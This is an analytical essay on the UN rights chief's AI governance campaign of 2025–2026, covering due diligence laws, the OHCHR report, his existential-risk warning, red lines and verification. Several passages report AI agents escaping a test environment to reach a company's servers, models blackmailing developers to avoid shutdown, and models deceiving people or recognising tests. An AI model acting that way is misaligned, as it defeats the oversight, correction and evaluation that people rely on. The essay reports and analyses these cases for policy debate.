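Lawmakers cut less than the experts had feared. The Commission had proposed moving the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to governments, but the final law left a weaker version of it with companies.

### The proposed UN treaty and the Working Group

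A global treaty on business and human rights could make due diligence compulsory in every country that ratified it. The Human Rights Council voted in June 2014 to open negotiations, by 20 to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU countries on the Council voted against. Government negotiators held their eleventh session in October 2025, and Türk spoke in favour of the talks a month later, but there is still no agreed treaty. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has opposed the treaty from the beginning and would not be bound by it without ratifying it.

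The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a body of independent experts, presented its report on AI to the Council in June 2025. The report focused on governments and companies that buy and use AI they did not develop. More than 75 governments, companies, campaign groups and academics sent written evidence.

The Working Group found that buyers often know much less about AI than sellers and have little time to question sellers' claims. Few companies make the systems, so a public body can become dependent on one supplier. The group therefore wants governments to assess a system's effects on human rights before they sign a contract, when they can still refuse or demand changes. Chile, for instance, uses standard tender documents to ask suppliers for fairness statistics and an analysis of bias.

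The Working Group also criticised the EU for banning certain AI systems at home while letting companies export them. When she presented the report, the group's chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, called for clear limits on uses such as predictive policing. The experts told companies that they "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities", according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. On this view, the supermarket chain should assess its hiring tool even though the AI Act does not require it to.

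A New York City law that the Working Group cites as an example shows how such a duty can fail. It requires an independent bias audit of software that employers use in hiring or promotion. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the invented test, and the employer must publish the result. The law sets no minimum result. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. It covers only software that largely replaces human judgement, and it lets employers decide whether theirs does.

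### The OHCHR report of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 Türk's office published a report on what states must do about AI. The report resulted from *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote. In the Guiding Principles, companies carry out due diligence, but according to García Salamanca in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the new report treats it as an obligation of governments under international law.

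OHCHR based the argument on old cases. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to United States farmland from a Canadian smelter's fumes. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that struck British warships, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. OHCHR also relied on a May 2025 opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which demanded stricter due diligence from states on climate change. The common idea is that a government must act on dangers it knows or ought to know about. Researchers have documented bias and automated errors for years, so a government that buys a biased welfare system can no longer claim it had no way of knowing the risk.

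In OHCHR's view, AI calls for more care because AI systems are hard to explain, can spread a small error across a whole population, and depend on huge amounts of personal data. The companies behind one system may also be based in many countries, none of which supervises the whole system.

OHCHR says states should repeatedly assess how their own use of AI affects human rights, from design and training data to monitoring and remedies, and consult the people affected. They should publish the assessments, keep public registers of the systems they use, and let people contest a decision and have a human review it, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In policing, border control, welfare and the armed forces, they should not use a system if they cannot reduce its risks effectively. García Salamanca reads this as shifting the burden of proof to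 governments, which would have to show that a system is safe before using it. That puts OHCHR's position close to the comparison with medicines that Türk made in Geneva three weeks later.

The report also partly explains who should "demand" the assessments Türk called for in February. OHCHR wants states to regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure companies, and to require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real use. According to CADE, supervisors should be able to investigate and order an audit where the risks are higher. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre adds that a government buying AI should insist on an independent assessment and write safeguards into the contract.

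With an independent audit, companies would no longer be the only judges of their own assessments. But the laws that OHCHR offers governments as models are weaker than its argument. García Salamanca lists three: the EU's due diligence directive, the AI Act and South Korea's law. Lawmakers had already narrowed the directive, were about to postpone the AI Act and had attached no fine to the relevant part of the South Korean law.

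The legal argument is also open to challenge. Experts can trace smoke from a smelter that crosses a border and damages a field, but the harm done by a recruitment model trained in one country, adapted in another and used in a third is much harder to attribute to any one government. The Inter-American Court's opinion carries little weight in Europe or Asia, and OHCHR's reading of the law is not binding. García Salamanca notes that OHCHR ends by offering its advice but does not explain how to enforce these obligations against a government that lacks the will or the skill to meet them. OHCHR's technology staff has been cut back, so it may struggle to provide even that advice.

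### Design, rollout and marketing

These laws cover rollout better than the other two of Türk's three moments. Article 27, the Korean provision and New York's audits apply before a system is used on people or offered to them, and the Digital Services Act requires a new assessment before a platform launches a risky feature. However, Article 27 will not cover most private employers.

At the design stage, these laws mostly apply to developers whose product belongs to a listed category. From December 2027, the EU will require the maker of a hiring tool to look for risks to rights while building it. The maker of a general-purpose model must already assess systemic risks, but has considerable freedom to decide whether a threat to privacy or equality counts as a systemic risk. None of these laws requires a developer to ask the people concerned whether it should build the product at all.

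Under the AI Act, a developer's marketing can affect whether its system is high-risk. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is determined partly from the developer's advertising and sales material. Promoting a chatbot for choosing job applicants can therefore bring it under the high-risk rules. If the company doesn't mention hiring, or forbids it in the terms of use, the chatbot may stay outside those rules even if the company suspects that some customers use it to choose applicants. An employer that uses it that way can then legally become the "provider" and take on the developer's duties.

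## The warning of existential risk and the responses, July to December 2026

On 7 September 2026 Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A week later he wrote to governments and AI companies. In February he had asked companies to assess their own products, but now he wanted governments to agree on limits and outsiders to check that companies kept to them.

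### The scientific panel and the first Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research for governments without telling them which policies to adopt. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, and it cannot make binding rules.

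The panel published a preliminary report for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. The panel found that AI's capabilities are outpacing the understanding needed to govern them, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reported. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, which is a problem for anyone assessing it.

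According to UN News (2026), Bengio also warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. He did not say that such harm was likely.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate on the same panel, was more worried about harm that has already happened. She said the first generation of AI made lies spread faster on social media, especially lies full of fear, anger and hate. She called the result an "information Armageddon" because a democracy cannot work if people can't tell fact from fiction. Her account fits Türk's example of Myanmar much better than Bengio's does.

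UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety as the first of his four priorities. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to the text published by the UN. He argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody. Türk's demand for independent verification two months later therefore had support at the top of the UN.

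Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, pointed out that the frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that developing countries fear being left behind. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after this one, though the industry replaces its leading models several times a year.

### A second term

Türk won his second term in July by 144 votes to 10, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. Reuters called the second term "unprecedented" in *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026), carried by Citizen Digital. One of his predecessors, Navi Pillay, received a two-year extension in 2012.

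The rules allow only one renewal, so Türk will never need a government's vote for this post again. In the September speech he demanded accountability for deaths in American immigration custody and condemned Russia's reported use of autonomous drones. His independence makes the warning about AI more credible, but it doesn't help him with the American government, which had just tried to stop his reappointment and has more power over most of the leading developers than any other government.

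### The speech of 7 September

AI was one of many subjects in Türk's speech opening the Council's 63rd session, along with more than 60 wars, the murder of women, racism and the climate. But he said the relationship between AI and "our human agency" would be a priority for the years ahead, and complained that everybody acknowledged the need to govern AI while little happened, according to UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*.

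Raja reported in *UN* (2026) that Türk saw some progress and welcomed the panel and the Dialogue, the European Commission's steps on online platform accountability, and South Korea's work on AI governance. Türk also said it was little wonder that people were rejecting AI and even refusing to use it, and that governments and companies should listen to them.

Türk then said he shared the concern of "industry insiders" about existential risk. He said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety and security before it was too late. At a minimum, he wanted agreed red lines, independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. He added that people also needed to consider AI's effects on employment practices, democracy and the environment.

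He addressed the demand for red lines both to the countries that host AI and to those in its supply chains. The second group includes countries with influence over AI developers. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that developers need, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. A small country that could never regulate OpenAI directly may therefore still have bargaining power.

Both of Türk's examples have a basis in fact, but they are different kinds of evidence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment and gained access to servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents during testing, according to Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded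 that evidence from the OpenAI incident be preserved, according to The Next Web.

Gizmodo suggested that the blackmail example probably refers to research Anthropic published in 2025, in which models faced invented situations in a fictional company. The experiment is evidence of what a model may do when researchers give it a motive and an opportunity, whereas the July incident affected a real company's servers.

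Türk did not explain how either kind of behaviour could end in disaster for humanity. A spokeswoman for his office told Reuters that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. She also said the "dangerous agent-training behaviours" in the Hugging Face incident suggested that frontier AI was advancing faster than its safeguards.

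Her explanation is easier to defend than the speech, but it describes a smaller danger. A long power cut can kill many people, and a country may take decades to recover from a ruined election, but humanity would survive both. To call the risk existential, one would have to argue that AI could cause many such failures at once, or that people would come to depend on systems they could no longer correct. Bengio and others have made such arguments. Türk relied on the insiders' concern without repeating their reasoning.

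The UN's edited extracts from the speech leave out the sentence about existential risk but keep the red lines and the criticism of powerful companies. Several news outlets put existential risk in their headlines. That phrase got much of the attention, as "Frankenstein" had ten months earlier.

### A week of warnings from inside the industry

The day after Türk's speech, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that another Anthropic employee, who stayed at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

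A number like that is an opinion, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. The opinion still matters because people with access to the most advanced models hold it. If engineers at an aircraft company gave a new plane a one in ten chance of crashing, passengers would want to know, even if the engineers could not show how they got the figure.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to keep developing AI but take enough time to put safeguards in place. He also proposed third-party testing, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI said they agreed. *How only 10 days shook the course of AI* (2026), a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, described those days as a turning point for the industry.

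### The letter of 14 September

Türk sent his open letter two days after Amodei's essay. He welcomed the proposal, and self-regulation in general, but called voluntary measures "nowhere near sufficient". He wrote that the world was relying almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices about AI for all of humanity.

Türk's main demands were that the states hosting frontier companies verify what AI systems can do, make human rights due diligence compulsory, and require the companies to report serious incidents. He argued that these states have a "particular obligation" to make the companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they don't. He also called on all states and companies to work out how to govern frontier models through international bodies, on the basis of human rights law.

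Türk named China and the United States as the countries at the forefront of AI. He wrote that they should align their approaches so that competition between them does not lead to a "race to the bottom". He added that no country could govern AI alone, and that no single firm should choose the dangers everyone else has to live with.

Incident reporting is the most practical of these demands. Developers usually know about a failure first and can choose how much to tell the public. A legal duty to report would inform officials while they could still act, and other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. The EU and California already require some reporting of this kind for the most capable models, so other governments could build on existing rules. Reporting would be much less useful if each country kept its reports to itself, since the next failure may happen in a different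 country.

Türk used the word "existential" loosely in the letter. He wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" and said unchecked AI threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. Losing one's privacy to a data broker is a serious harm, but it is not existential in the usual sense. This wording brings many concerns together in one appeal, but makes it harder to tell which of them needs an emergency response.

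Türk wrote that young people now entering adulthood will inherit the results of decisions in which they have no say, and that safety must include future generations. This is difficult for impact assessments because, under the Guiding Principles, a company should consult the people it may harm, and it cannot consult people who have not been born.

### What changed after February

| | February interview | Speech of 7 September | Letter of 14 September |
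|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Companies | Countries that host AI or supply it, and the industry | Above all, states that host frontier companies |
| Main demand | Human rights impact assessments | Agreed red lines | National rules and aligned international standards |
| Who checks | Not specified | Independent verifiers | States verify capabilities |
| Place of assessment | The central measure | One concern among several | Part of compulsory due diligence |

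Türk still called for human rights impact assessments in September, but they were no longer his main answer. In his February interview with UN News, he had wanted companies to carry them out. He now wanted the law to require due diligence, which includes such assessments.

Competition is a good reason for this. Suppose two developers are working on equally powerful models, and each finds in its own assessment that the next version could be dangerous. If both wait, both are safer and neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the dangerous model gets built anyway. Each developer therefore has a reason to go ahead whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that neither did.

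Both developers already know about the danger, so better assessments do not solve this problem. A common limit can, but only if each developer can be confident that the other is keeping to it, which is why red lines need independent verification. The same reasoning applies to China and the United States and explains why Türk asked them to align their rules.

The argument depends on the developers agreeing about the danger. A developer that thinks its rival's fears are exaggerated may not want a common limit. The argument also doesn't apply to most of the harms Türk discussed in February. An employer, for example, doesn't need a treaty with China to check whether a hiring tool rejects too many women.

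### Banning a use and limiting an ability

A red line is an agreed limit on what AI may do or be used for, whatever the benefit. The phrase became common at the UN in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an appeal for such limits. Malay Mail's *Scientists, Nobel laureates say AI must not cross red lines* (2025) gives examples including control of weapons and mass surveillance. The signers wanted governments to have the limits in place by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). They also wanted an independent body to enforce them. When Türk spoke, less than four months before the deadline, governments had not agreed on such limits.

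The EU already bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The Next Web observes that these bans all concern how people use AI, while Türk was talking about what a system can do.

A ban on a use restricts what someone may do with a system. For example, an employer may not use software to read its workers' emotions, although the software may exist and a hospital may be allowed to use it on patients. To enforce the ban, an inspector has to find out what the employer did. A limit on ability applies earlier, to the developer, who may not build or release a system that can do a certain thing, even if nobody has yet asked it to.

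Bans on uses work poorly when no person has chosen the harmful act. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were in a test and no customer was using them for a forbidden purpose, so a list of banned uses would have given Hugging Face little protection. A limit on the capabilities agents may have outside a highly secure environment would have been more relevant.

Limits on ability have a different weakness, because many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. A ban on uses can prohibit only the break-in, which most countries already punish. A strict limit on the ability would also deprive the hospital of help. Governments might reasonably accept that loss where few people need the ability, as with making biological weapons, but not for most computer security work.

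Türk's phrase "too powerful" also conflates what a system can do with what it tends to do. A model that escapes from a secure environment can reasonably be called powerful, because escaping takes considerable skill. Blackmail takes much less skill, since almost any model that can write a decent email can write a threat, and no regulator could remove that ability without also removing the ability to write emails. The problem with a model that blackmails people is its behavior. A sensible red line here would forbid developers from releasing a model that resists being switched off, regardless of how powerful it is.

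Governments already set thresholds based on what an AI model can do, as in the American order of June 2026, or on computing power as a proxy for that, as in the EU's AI Act. Neither the order nor the Act forbids anyone from exceeding its threshold. Türk wants governments to agree on a point at which a developer must stop.

### How anyone would check

Someone would have to write each limit as a test. To test for escapes, a regulator might give a model a fixed task in a sealed environment, run it many times and count how often the model escapes. Even if it never escaped in 1,000 independent runs, its true escape rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a million runs in ordinary use would produce up to 3,000 escapes. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without an escape.

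Computers can carry out millions of short runs, so this much testing may be feasible. But the calculation depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in use, which Bengio's warning gives reason to doubt. Testers can make their tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings and keep monitoring it after release. Without these measures, a red line on behaviour could favour the model that is best at hiding what it would do.

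According to The Next Web, the industry has resisted independent verification more consistently than any other demand. Yet five days after the speech, Amodei proposed third-party testing, and his main rivals backed him. This may have narrowed the disagreement, but it hasn't ended it, because a company that invites testers can still choose them, decide what they see and keep the results private. Under independent verification, someone else would make those decisions, and the company could not waive the consequences of a bad result.

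Verification between countries is harder still. American inspectors would need enough access to a Chinese data centre to see what developers are training there, and Chinese inspectors would want the same in the United States. Each side would suspect the other of stealing its methods. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar suspicions for decades, but they can measure uranium and count warheads. A copy of an AI model fits on a few storage drives, and a developer can change the model's abilities by training it further after an inspector has left.

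### What companies and governments did next

In September the companies agreed on a principle. Daily Sabah's *AI rivals agree on need to slow* (2026), an Associated Press report published two days after Türk's letter, carried the headline "AI rivals agree on need to slow but turning it into practice is harder". Putting the principle into practice is harder partly because of the competition problem and partly because "pacing" can mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a halt, so a company can support pacing without committing itself to either.

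On 23 September leading developers urged the UN Security Council to establish international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. They warned that AI could escape human control, help people develop biological weapons and concentrate power in too few hands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of opportunities for creativity and discovery but said AI could outpace institutions. By then the industry and Türk were describing much the same dangers, including the concentration of power, which he had complained about since the Geneva forum.

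The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which neither Türk nor the Human Rights Council can do. But the United States and China each have a veto, so either could block binding standards. Because the Council deals with peace and security, its standards would probably cover weapons and loss of control before discrimination or the pay of data labellers.

Developers also changed some of their procedures. In November, OpenAI announced safety cases and staged reviews, which meet part of Türk's demand because a review before each step gives the company several chances to stop. But OpenAI sets those rules itself and could relax them, as developers have done with earlier commitments.

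Countries brought competing AI proposals to the Human Rights Council's September session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Some competition is normal in a body of 47 governments and can improve a text, but it is less helpful for red lines, because a limit that only half the relevant countries accept gives developers in the other half an advantage.

### "Medieval" control, November 2026

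In an interview on 19 November, Türk said that AI was being run in a medieval way. He argued that AI may sound futuristic but is really an age-old story about power, according to Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026). After warning about AI that nobody controls, he had returned to the subject of his first Frankenstein speech a year earlier, the people who control the technology.

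The complaint that a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI is compatible with the fear that nobody will be able to switch it off, because the two concern different kinds of control. The head of a company can decide to build a model, how fast to build it and whom to sell it to, without being able to predict everything it will do. Similarly, a medieval lord could start a war without giving his peasants a say, but he could not be sure how it would end.

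The comparison describes users less well, because a customer can cancel a subscription and switch to another chatbot, while a peasant usually could not leave his lord's land. It better describes people who never chose the system, such as benefit claimants whose welfare office uses AI. They can't switch, and they have no vote in the company that made it.

"Medieval" in some ways suits Türk's purposes better than Frankenstein's monster. It draws attention to institutions and implies a remedy, since parliaments and courts eventually limited the power of kings and lords. However, this took them centuries, and they usually had to impose the limits on unwilling rulers.

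### A warning without enforcement

Türk cannot make anyone draw a red line and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states, so the countries with the largest developers can ignore both. IHRB had already raised this problem with the Global Dialogue's organisers. It wanted them to address what leverage exists when major AI companies refuse to take part or comply, and thought a system with no answer would lack credibility.

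Türk's letter contains part of an answer, because he asked the host states to use powers they already have. The American government got Anthropic's newest models withdrawn within hours in June, and China's government decides which AI products its citizens may use. Neither government needs the UN's permission to demand incident reports from its own companies. Other governments can keep products that have not passed an independent test out of their markets, or require such a test for public contracts. The countries that supply chips also have leverage, though using it could cost their companies a lot of business.

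According to The Next Web, Türk's office can name companies and publicly state a threshold on its own. It thought he had done both in the speech, and listed the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Reuters and Gizmodo reported that he had named nobody. The threshold, "too powerful", is too vague for a regulator to apply. He would have used his position better by proposing two or three precise limits and publicly asking each host government whether it accepted them.

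Türk's defenders can point to the Guiding Principles, which are not binding but still shaped later laws. But thirteen years passed between the Council's endorsement of the principles in 2011 and the EU's AI Act, and the Act's most relevant duties are still not in force. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, this pace is far too slow. The history of the principles is more encouraging for Türk's work on discrimination and privacy than for his warning about extinction.

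### Extinction and present harms

Some of the UN's own experts disliked the tone of the September debate. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and member of the scientific panel, said it was important to invest in science that separates what people know from what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. The experts were criticising people in the industry, but Türk had explicitly taken up industry insiders' concerns.

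Barral works for a company that would have to follow any new rules, so her view should be treated with some caution. So should warnings from developers, since a developer that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors how powerful it is. Her point about evidence still holds, regardless of who makes it. Türk gave two examples of alarming behaviour but did not explain how it could lead to catastrophe or estimate the odds, so listeners who already doubted the danger had little reason to change their minds.

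A related objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as women depicted in fake sexual images or applicants rejected by biased software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms throughout.

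That is good evidence about public opinion, at least in the short term, but weak evidence about officials, who have limited staff and must choose which risks to work on. Among officials, the worst dangers have crowded out more ordinary ones. The EU's Code of Practice gives cyberattacks and loss of control priority over threats to equality or privacy, and the secret American framework is about security.

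If Türk had spoken only about bias and disinformation, he would have ignored incidents that developers themselves reported. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should start with the most severe harms, and human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three of Ruggie's tests. It would affect everyone, kill them, and leave nobody to compensate, so a low probability would not justify leaving it out of an assessment.

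In March 2026, a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government had already signed a declaration calling on governments to act on both present harms and catastrophic risks. The signers included Bengio and Mary Robinson, a former High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published the declaration in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). In his letter, Türk took the same position as the signers by asking for due diligence as well as the verification of capabilities.

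Some measures serve both purposes. An inspector with access to a model can test whether it tries to escape and whether it rates women's job applications lower than men's. A law on incident reports can cover both a break-in by AI agents and a welfare system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families. Other measures serve only one purpose. Limiting a model's hacking ability does not fix a biased hiring tool, and consulting job applicants will not reveal whether a model can break out of a laboratory.

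Türk's letter also contains a principle for deciding between them, which got less attention than the warning. He wrote that the risks of AI, and its governance, should be judged primarily by their impact on human rights. A state that secretly vets models for hacking ability, or uses fear of a catastrophe to control what a chatbot may say, would therefore have to justify doing so by the same standard as the developers it regulates.
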